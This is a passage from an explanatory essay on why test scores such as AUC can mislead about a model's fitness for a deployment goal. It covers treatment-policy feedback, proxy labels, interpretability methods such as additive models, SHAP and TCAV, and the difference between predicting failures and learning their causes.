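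Under the new policy there are 90 survivors and 110 deaths, which again make 9,900 pairs. The correctly ranked pairs rise to 70 × 80 = 5,600 and the ties fall to 3,700, for an AUC of (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900, or about 0.75. Twenty more people have died, yet the model separates survivors from the dead better because the centre widened the gap in survival between the two patient groups. Someone who chose among the three policies by AUC would pick this one, which has the most deaths. The best policy keeps all 110 survivors and spares half of the patients the side effects, but leaves the AUC at 0.65.

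A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that, without preventive drugs, 40 of 100 patients the model labels high-risk and 10 of 100 it labels low-risk would have a heart attack. If a clinic starts treating the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall from 40 to 15, the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that had helped to prevent 25 heart attacks.

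A change in AUC therefore means little unless one knows whom the clinic treated before and whom it treats now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for their simple setting:

| Clinic previously treated | Clinic now treats only | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
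| Everyone | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the first row and the heart clinic in the last. In each row, only one group's treatment changes. A rise in AUC means this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's, and the history shows whether they improved or worsened.

Calibration behaves differently. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients survived after the policy changed, so a calibration check would raise an alarm. It would also raise one at the heart clinic, where the model predicted a 40% risk and only 15% of the patients had a heart attack. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, one of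 two things is true:

the treatment policy did not change, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome

Perfect calibration before and after is thus a sign that using the model did not change the outcome it predicts. The researchers conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions, which seems slightly too strong. If the centre used the model to treat only the fast group, the predictions would remain calibrated at 70% and 40%, yet 100 people would avoid a pointless treatment. The label doesn't capture this benefit because it records survival, not side effects.

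These theorems assume one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. They also assume that the clinic previously treated either everyone or no one, now treats exactly one of the two groups, and sees the same mix of patients throughout. Few real clinics fit that description, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave features with more than two values, and past policies that varied between patients, to later work. They used no patient data, but their simulations found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even with treatment effects of ordinary size. They also cite small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. This example shows that hospitals make decisions of this form, but not that these scores have harmed anyone.

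Retraining on recent data may make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the records contain no similar patients who survived on ECMO, and a retrained model estimates their chance at 0%. The new model fits the new data better. But the machines may have improved in those years, and the new model makes the hospital even less likely to find out whether ECMO would have helped.

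Operators' actions can also distort a comparison between two models. Hospitals often phone discharged patients to prevent readmission. If the calls work best for the patients model A ranks as high-risk, many of those patients stay at home and A seems to have raised false alarms. Model B, which ranked them lower, may then look more accurate. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) derives the conditions under which averaging the AUCs of treated and untreated patients selects the wrong model. The AUC is unbiased when calculated only on patients whom a randomised trial assigned to no intervention, but a hospital that calls everyone above a fixed risk score has no such group.

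### What a score does establish

A good test score is evidence that a model predicts its label well for cases like those in the test set, as long as people keep treating those cases in the same way. Sometimes that is all an operator needs. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens* between systems that predictions can influence and systems they can't. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, and it predicts exactly what someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know, so a record of accurate forecasts is a good reason to rely on it.

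Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals want an alarm that warns of it before their staff notice. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a health record software company. The model had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

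The model had not used information from the future, but it could use the record of tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Those orders help to predict sepsis without telling the doctor anything new. The fall in AUC shows that the first score did not indicate how the model would perform when hospitals most needed it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues note that excluding predictions also changes which patients and moments count, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on such clues.

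The updated version of the model did much better on a similar check. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases the model detected, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. An overall AUC can therefore be close to the AUC at the stage that matters, but hospitals have to check this for each model.

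Even an early and accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it and the action works. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps in between. The clinician has to consider the recommendation and may follow or change it, and the patient may or may not receive the intended treatment. The same model with the same cut-off can therefore lead to different outcomes in two hospitals. Two groups of doctors might each overrule it for a fifth of their patients, with one group correcting its mistakes and the other dismissing its best warnings. The model's AUC on past records would be the same in both hospitals.

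A better metric would solve part of the problem. If a hospital can measure health need, it can test a model trained to predict cost against that measure, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the care-management algorithm. The hospital doesn't need to measure health need for every patient. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the real outcome for a subset that may be too small to train a model but is large enough to compare choices of features.

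The subset has to resemble the people the operator will use the model on. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on proxy outcomes in science and industry, warns that a model can pass accuracy and calibration checks on an unrepresentative labelled sample and still give biased estimates for the whole population. Correcting the estimates with such a sample can leave the bias in place or increase it. For instance, a hospital that measured need only in patients who came for a check-up would learn little about those who rarely see a doctor.

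Changing the metric's formula helps much less than changing the label. A metric might count a missed case as ten times worse than a false alarm, which is useful if missed cases really are that much worse, but it still counts cases according to the recorded label. If the label is arrest, the metric penalizes the model more for failing to predict arrests and gives no information about undetected crimes.

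For some goals, no record contains the real outcome. Courts have no complete list of undetected offences, and a hospital cannot observe how a patient it treated would have fared without treatment or, in Tal's examples, under equal care. In such cases an evaluator can compare groups in a trial or test the assumptions that connect the proxy to the goal, but cannot calculate the model's error on the goal case by case. Similarly, the engineer's test set contains no breakdown rate for a design that nobody has built.

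## How can an explanation reveal it?

An explanation can expose a mismatch even when nobody has measured the deployment goal, because the operator checks the explanation against their own knowledge instead of against labels. The operator starts with an account of what the model relies on, such as a list of features and their effects, and considers whether a model built for the deployment goal would rely on the same things in the same way. If it wouldn't, the operator asks how that pattern got into the data. It may come from chance, a quirk of record-keeping, or a difference between the training target and the deployment goal.

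Suppose the engineer learns that the failure predictor relies mostly on the hours since an engine's last service and on which airline flies it. A maintenance crew would expect both factors to matter, but a designer can't choose either. The engineer can therefore see within minutes that the model is little help with design, which the AUC would not have shown.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project on cost-effective health care trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one data set a neural net reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.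 On a second data set, the neural net led by only about 0.02. The team judged the neural net too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

Their reason came from a less accurate model. The project had also trained a system that learns rules people can read, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

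The rule therefore predicted risk correctly but was dangerous as a guide to admissions. In an invented example, 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 6%. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it withdraws the care that kept the risk at 6%. An insurer setting aside money for future claims would not have this problem, and Caruana points out that the asthma pattern would make its forecasts more accurate.

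Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues already knew that their data did not quite fit their goal. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, none of whom had been treated at home. To use the predictions to decide whom to admit, the researchers had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested this assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

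Their test scores could not show whether the assumption was true, because the test patients had been in hospital too. All eight models in the study had error rates within one percentage point of each other. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. Unlike these figures, the asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

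The team could have fixed how the neural net handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the net because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive care, so the net might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find the weight responsible and change it.

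The team inferred from the rules that the neural net had learned the pattern, but nobody had looked inside the net to confirm it. The inference was reasonable because the pattern was in the data and a second readable model had also found it. However, models with nearly identical outputs can differ in what they rely on. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares three models that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their predictions correlated above 0.99, while their explanations correlated below 0.26. The scans all came from one site, and some of the disagreement may be due to LIME, the only explanation method used, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. Even so, an operator should get an explanation of the model they plan to use, not of a similar one.

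### Reading an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which is about as accurate as more complex methods but still readable. It had 46 features, including age, medical history and laboratory results. It has the form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ converts the value of one feature into points that raise or lower the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because the model only adds these terms up, people can plot each one and see everything it contributes. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs.

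The readable model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In this case, readability did not reduce accuracy. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between readability and accuracy, especially for tables of meaningful features such as medical records.

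The asthma term was again negative. For example, suppose a patient's baseline and other terms add up to −2.0 and the asthma term is −0.4 (these numbers are also invented).

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| 0, after deletion | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| +0.4, after a doctor's correction | −1.6 | 16.8% |

If the hospital admits patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, it would send this patient home under the original model and admit her under either edited version. Each edit changes one number or curve and leaves the other terms unchanged.

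The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and would edit these terms as well if further investigation confirmed it. The rule-learning system of the 1990s had not produced a rule about chest pain, which supports the team's earlier fear that the neural net might contain other problems they could not see.

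Some odd terms had different causes. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded blood urea test, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The heart-rate curve was strange because rates between 40 and 120 were considered normal and coded as zero in the hospitals' records, so the data contained no values in that range. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out chance. In each case, explaining the plot required more data or someone familiar with the hospitals.

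### What an edit can and cannot repair

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for editing additive models and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model treats a patient with asthma as having average risk, other things being equal. They call the edit conservative, because asthma arguably should raise the risk, and say that further experiments are needed.

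An edit like this makes the model safer for admissions but can lower its test score, because the test labels come from the same hospitals as the training labels. If 6% of asthma patients in the records died, predicting 6% for each of them gives a mean squared error of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Raising the prediction to 11% adds (0.11 − 0.06)² = 0.0025, for an error of 0.0589.

Wang and colleagues saw a small fall of this kind when they edited the age term. The original model predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. The physicians feared that this would deprive these patients of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, as the model misclassified two more of the 28 patients affected. But a foolish edit would also lower the score, so an operator cannot tell from a fall whether the edit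 was wise. One data scientist who tried the tool worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted.

Deleting the asthma term does not recover the risk without treatment either. In the invented example, an asthma patient's risk at home is 25%, while the edited model predicts close to the average of 11%. The records contain no asthma patients treated at home, so no method can calculate the 25% from them without further assumptions. A doctor can choose a positive value for the term, but that value is a judgement. The other 55 terms have the same limitation. Even the curve for age describes the risk to people in hospital, and nobody can tell from these data how much steeper it would be at home.

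Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training and recommends keeping such features in a model that people can read and edit. One reason is that a retrained model could pick up part of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to notice. Removing past spending helped in the health-cost example, but there the remaining features described illness more directly.

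### Methods for models that people cannot read

Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no short list of terms to plot, so people use post-hoc explanations instead.

**Shapley-value attribution.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The credit for feature i is:

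φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, |F| is their number, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the model's average prediction when one knows only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that prediction when one also learns feature i, and the formula averages this change over every order in which one could learn the features.

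Suppose a model has only two features, asthma and age, and predicts a 12% risk of death for an 85-year-old with asthma. The average prediction is 11% for all patients, 6% for those with asthma, and 20% for 85-year-olds.

| Order of learning | Credit to asthma | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, then age | 6 − 11 = −5 | 12 − 6 = +6 |
| Age, then asthma | 12 − 20 = −8 | 20 − 11 = +9 |
| Average | −6.5 | +7.5 |

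The credits add up to +1 percentage point, the difference between this patient's 12% and the average of 11%. A doctor who saw only the prediction would find nothing odd, since it is close to average. The attribution shows that asthma has cancelled out most of the predicted risk added by being 85.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide the credit additively while satisfying three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These conditions concern the model's output, so they do not ensure that the output suits the goal. The full calculation is impractical for models with many features, since 46 features have about 70 trillion subsets. Software therefore uses approximations, many of which treat the features as independent. If asthma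 and wheezing usually occur together, such an approximation may evaluate the model on combinations that rarely occur in real patients.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have led the model to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Unlike a counterfactual outcome, such an explanation concerns only what the model's decision depends on, and Wachter and colleagues stress that giving the explanation requires no knowledge of cause and effect.

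For the patient in the additive example, the explanation could be that the model would have recommended hospital if she did not have asthma. Any doctor would object to that. But several changes can flip the same decision, and the method usually looks for the smallest. It might instead report that the model would have admitted her if she were a few years older, which sounds sensible. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied explanations, which would also make a problem like this easier to notice.

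**Concept-based tests.** In an image model, the features are pixels, and a list of important pixels is hard to compare with a goal. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test called TCAV for concepts that people can name. To test whether stripes matter to a model that recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and runs both through the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets. Finally, the test checks whether a small step in this direction would raise the zebra score of each zebra picture:

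TCAV score = zebra pictures whose score would rise / all zebra pictures

If the score would rise for 80 of 100 pictures, the result is 0.8. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They discard concepts whose results do not differ reliably from 0.5.

They tried the test on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease (grade 1), the model gave considerable importance to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease (grade 2), and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. This was an error in predicting the label rather than a mismatched objective, but the same test could expose a mismatch. For instance, a company could test whether a model that rates job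 applicants' videos relies on gender. As with Coston's test, the user has to think of the concept first.

**Training-example ranking.** Instead of listing features, one can look for the past cases that did most to produce a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so they estimate the answer:

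change in loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) × g(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(old)

n is the number of training examples, and each g describes how the loss on a case changes as the model's parameters change. H measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In a test with a simple model on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The theory doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, but Koh and Liang found the estimates useful there too.

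Suppose a very simple model predicts the death rate among 50 past asthma patients, of whom 3 died, so it predicts 6%. Without one of the survivors it would predict 3/49, or 6.1%, and without one of the patients who died, 2/49, or 4.1%. In the terms of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), the survivors have a positive influence on the prediction of low risk, because removing one makes the model less confident in it. Someone who read the survivors' full records would find that most had been in intensive care, even if the model had no feature for it. But each survivor changes the prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points, so they would have to read many records together to see the pattern.

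The methods suit different kinds of gap:

| Method | Gap it can expose | How the gap can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Treatment has distorted the outcomes, so a dangerous condition appears safe | The distorted feature is one of thousands of terms |
| Shapley-value attribution | The same distortion, in single cases or across many | Related features share the credit |
| Counterfactual explanation | A decision turns on something irrelevant or perverse for a new use | The method reports a more sensible-looking change |
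| Concept-based test | The model relies on a concept that the goal rules out | Nobody thinks to test the concept |
| Training-example ranking | The labels record something other than what the operator wants | The operator sees only the features and labels, without the full records |

None of these methods directly reveals a part of the goal that the label omits. An operator who sees the full list of features may notice that none concerns fuel consumption, but the method will not identify the omission.

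### When the explanation looks fine

A conflict between an explanation and the goal is good evidence that something needs investigating. The absence of a conflict is much weaker evidence that the model is fit for use, because an explanation doesn't show what the model lacks. The pneumonia model, for example, had no feature for intensive care. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) suggests that with such a feature, a better model could have given the more coherent explanation that asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk. Doctors would have had less to work out themselves, but the model still wouldn't have been ready for use, because someone deciding whether to admit a patient doesn't yet know whether the patient will go to intensive care.

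Race was also missing from the features of the algorithm that predicted health costs, so no attribution could have assigned any importance to race. The algorithm's features looked sensible, which can make a wrong label hard to notice when the label and the goal share most of their predictors.

The same difficulty affects a second model that Wang and colleagues edited, whose label records whether a child received treatment for sepsis. The curve for body temperature was high at both ends, as doctors would expect, because fever and very low temperature are both signs of sepsis. The physician flattened a small dip between 103°F and 104°F, which may have appeared because doctors wait to see whether fever medicine works before they treat for sepsis. The dip was a clue that the label depends on what doctors do. Without it, the curve would look much the same whether the label recorded sepsis or doctors'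 response to suspected sepsis. Flattening the dip also does not change the label, which still counts a child with untreated sepsis as a negative case.

Post-hoc explanations can also misdescribe the model. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, whose formula is secret. ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important. Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica was wrong to conclude that race was important to COMPAS itself, and that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear.

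Even a model that people can read may be hard to check if it is large. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Rather than go through them all, they took three patients and examined the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Sorting terms by importance makes the task manageable, but a term that matters only for a rare condition ends up far down the list, even though it could be as dangerous to patients with that condition as the asthma term.

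Finally, the reader has to know enough about the subject to recognise a conflict and judge what it means. Caruana says that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule, but it took doctors to explain it. Other surprises are harmless. Lipton notes that a model may associate vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination may be a sign that a patient is frail. A reader unaware of who tends to get vaccinated might conclude that the model was broken or that the vaccine didn't work.

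## Why does a model that predicts failures not show how to prevent them?

A model can predict failures from anything that tends to accompany them, including early symptoms, but a designer has to change a cause to prevent a failure. Records of past failures don't show which features are causes and which are symptoms, and symptoms are often better predictors because they appear closer in time to the failure.

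### An engine with a weak seal

Suppose an airline has records of 1,000 engines (all the numbers here are invented). Half of the 200 engines with a weak seal fail, as do 5% of the other 800, so 140 engines fail in all. A vibration alarm sounds for 90% of the engines that are going to fail and 5% of those that aren't, whether or not the seal is weak. The vibration is an early sign of damage but doesn't cause it.

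| Engines | Fail | Don't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak seal, alarm | 90 | 5 |
| Weak seal, no alarm | 10 | 95 |
| Good seal, alarm | 36 | 38 |
| Good seal, no alarm | 4 | 722 |

A model that uses only the alarm is right about 126 engines that fail and 817 that don't, for an accuracy of 94.3%. A model that uses only the seal is right 86.0% of the time, which is no better than predicting that no engine will fail. Using both features gives an accuracy of 94.5%, or two more correct predictions per thousand than the alarm alone, so a developer who wanted a simpler model could reasonably leave out the seal.

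The order is reversed for prevention, where the seal matters more than the vibration. If the designer strengthens the seal and the 200 engines then fail at the same 5% rate as the rest, the change prevents 90 of their 100 failures. Suppressing the vibration prevents none, because the damage continues anyway, and the maintenance crew loses its warning.

An explanation of the alarm-only model attributes its predictions entirely to the alarm. The designer can learn from this that the model detects failures already under way, so it suits a maintenance crew better than a design team. She can't learn what damages the engines, because the model doesn't use the seal and the explanation therefore leaves it out. At best, the vibration is a lead, since mechanics who take apart the noisy engines might find the seal.

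Giving the model both features is of limited help, because Shapley values still credit the alarm more than the seal. For an engine with a weak seal and a sounding alarm, the model predicts a 94.7% risk, against a fleet average of 14%. Shapley values assign 52.6 of the extra 80.7 percentage points to the alarm and 28.1 to the seal. Across all 1,000 engines, the average size of the credit is 17.7 points for the alarm and 9.9 for the seal. A designer who used this ranking to decide what to fix first would start with the alarm, which does not prevent failures.

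She might instead edit the records and see how the predictions change. This gives wrong answers for both features.

| Change | Failures prevented according to the model | Failures actually prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the 200 weak seals | 53 | 90 |
| Silence every alarm | 117 | 0 |

When she switches an alarm off in the data, the model predicts the same low risk as for engines whose alarm was off because they were healthy. When she changes a weak seal to a good one, she leaves the alarm on, although a better seal would have prevented much of the damage that set it off, so the model still predicts a high risk for many of these engines.

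Even the figure of 90 assumes that weak seals cause failures, which the records cannot confirm. The records would look the same if the seals were harmless and weak ones happened to be common in a batch of engines with bad bearings. New seals would then prevent no failures. Any model would fit the records equally well in either case, so its explanation could not show whether weak seals cause failures. The airline could find out by replacing the seals in a random half of the 200 engines and comparing failures between the two halves.

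### What real engine data contain

Researchers often test methods for predicting engine failure on simulated data from NASA. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), each simulated turbofan runs normally at first, then develops a fault. In the training data, the fault grows until the engine fails. The data include three operating settings and 21 sensor readings for every operating cycle. The task is to predict how many cycles an engine has left.

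These data would give a designer little help in preventing failures. They don't record how the engines differ in initial wear and manufacturing variation, which might interest her. The faults also have no physical origin. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) describes how the flow and efficiency of engine modules were made to decline exponentially to represent an "otherwise unspecified fault". The documentation identifies the deteriorating part as the high-pressure compressor and, in two of the four data sets, sometimes the fan. But nobody can trace the wear to a cause such as a weak seal, because the simulation doesn't include one.

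In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on these data and tested three methods for identifying the readings that mattered to a prediction. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading as the input changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. Occlusion blanks out small patches of data and records how the prediction changes. Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer network that control how much it draws on each moment in time.

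The researchers then erased the 20% of readings that each method had marked as most important. The predicted remaining life changed by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients and 35 for occlusion, but only 13 for attention. The attention weights came from a different network, so the comparison isn't exact. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against using these weights to identify a sensor, because in this set-up they indicate only when something mattered. When the researchers retrained the same kind of network from a different random start, the new rankings of readings correlated only moderately with the old ones, at 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. An engineer could therefore get a noticeably different list of important readings after retraining the model.

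These tests measure how well an explanation matches the model and how stable it is. An explanation could pass them all and still list only symptoms. For example, an explanation of the alarm-only model would pass easily, because erasing the alarm changes every prediction.

*CARLE* (2025), a study of rolling bearings, provides a real example similar to the vibration alarm. It used SHAP and LIME to explain predictions of remaining life at one early and one late point in a bearing's deterioration. At the early point, the variability of the vibration contributed most, which the study connects with small defects on the surface that the bearing rolls on. The defects cause the vibration, so the explanation makes physical sense and supports using the model as a warning system. To design a longer-lasting bearing, an engineer would still need to know what damaged the surface.

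The usual wording of these explanations makes it easy to mistake them for explanations of the failures themselves. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), which concerns Scania trucks, correctly describes a SHAP value as the effect of a feature on the model's prediction. A reader who overlooks the words "on the model's prediction" is left with a claim about what makes trucks break down. Even maintenance decisions require more than a SHAP plot. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes that turning a plot into a recommendation to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that a typical machine shop may not have.

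One alternative is to train part of the model on something closer to what mechanics want to know. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate of remaining life doesn't identify the component that is wearing out. The researchers used a newer NASA dataset of simulated engines that includes true health values for the fan, compressors and turbines. They trained the lower layers of their model to estimate these values from sensor readings, then froze those layers and trained only the upper ones to predict remaining life.

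When Henry and colleagues instead fitted the component-damage layer to remaining life, the typical error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles. But the layer's outputs could no longer be read as measures of component health, so they were less useful for showing a mechanic where to look. The researchers also withheld the engine's age from the model. Every simulated engine runs until it fails, so a model given the age could score well without detecting any wear.

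The results depend heavily on the sensors. Three of the ten health values could be estimated reliably from readings taken during cruise, and three more marginally. For the fan and the low-pressure compressor, none of the 286 possible combinations of three sensors was good enough. An airline would also rarely have true health values for engines in service. Even with a correct report that the high-pressure compressor is deteriorating, the designer knows which part to examine but not why it wears out.

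### The error that looks reasonable

A designer would probably realise that silencing an alarm cannot save an engine, but other symptoms are harder to recognise as such. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues, demonstrates this with a simulated software company.

The company wants to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions. It trains XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on records of 10,000 customers with eight features, such as discounts, advertising spending, monthly usage and the number of bugs each customer reported. The finance team needs the predictions to estimate revenue, and the model suits that purpose. Then a second team uses the same model to decide how to keep more customers.

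SHAP ranks discounts, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features. Dillon and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so they could compare the pattern the model learned for each feature with the true effect of changing it.

| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | More reports, more renewals | None (encountering bugs reduces renewals) |
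| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase |

Customers who need the product use it heavily, run into more bugs and bother to report them. They also renew. Sales staff give the biggest discounts to customers who seem uninterested, many of whom leave anyway. Both patterns result from how much customers need the product, which the company has no record of.

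The pattern linking more bugs to more renewals does little harm, because no manager would add bugs to increase renewals. Because the advice is absurd, the team asks where the pattern came from. They discover that the model describes who renews, not what makes them renew, which is the kind of mismatch an explanation is supposed to expose.

The advertising pattern arises in a similar way. Advertising has no effect on renewals here, because Dillon and colleagues multiplied it by zero in their equation for renewals. But the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have recently had an upgrade, and both of these increase renewals. XGBoost favours simple models, so it uses advertising as a stand-in for the two.

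This error is worse because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Most people expect advertising to work, and the SHAP values seem to confirm that it does. The team might discover its mistake only after raising the budget and seeing no increase in renewals. Without a comparison group, it might not discover it even then, since renewals could rise or fall for other reasons. A team that has already corrected for the bug reports may also trust the rest of the explanation too much.

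Statistical methods for estimating causes can correct the advertising error. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the features that might influence both spending and renewal.
2. Train another to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted.

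They did not, and the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It worked here because the company had recorded usage and upgrades. For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect when the true effect was positive, because it could not adjust for customers' unmeasured need. Dillon and colleagues conclude that such cases require an experiment or some other source of randomness.

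The model estimated the economy's effect correctly because, in the simulation, the economy varies independently of everything else that affects renewals. It underestimated the benefit of sales calls because it attributed part of that benefit to the customer interactions that the calls produced. The engine model underestimated the effect of the new seals for the same reason.

Dillon and colleagues designed their simulation to contain these problems, so it cannot show how common they are. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, found similar patterns in real sales data from 2019 to 2024. In their SHAP plots, for example, predicted sales rose slightly as customers' opinions became more negative. They used double machine learning to estimate how sellers' unresponsiveness affects sales. Unresponsiveness appeared to increase sales when they adjusted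 for one related feature, but to reduce sales when they adjusted for three.

Gupta and Surendran call the negative estimate correct because it is what one would expect, but they had no experiment to check it against. The change of sign shows that the first estimate was unreliable, but not that the second is right. Anyone using the same standard of plausibility would also have accepted the advertising error.

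### Risk and benefit are different rankings

Often an organisation already has a remedy and needs to decide who should get it. It is tempting to start with the people most likely to have a bad outcome. But the remedy does most good for people whose outcome it would change, and they may not be the ones at greatest risk. The quantity to rank by is the treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

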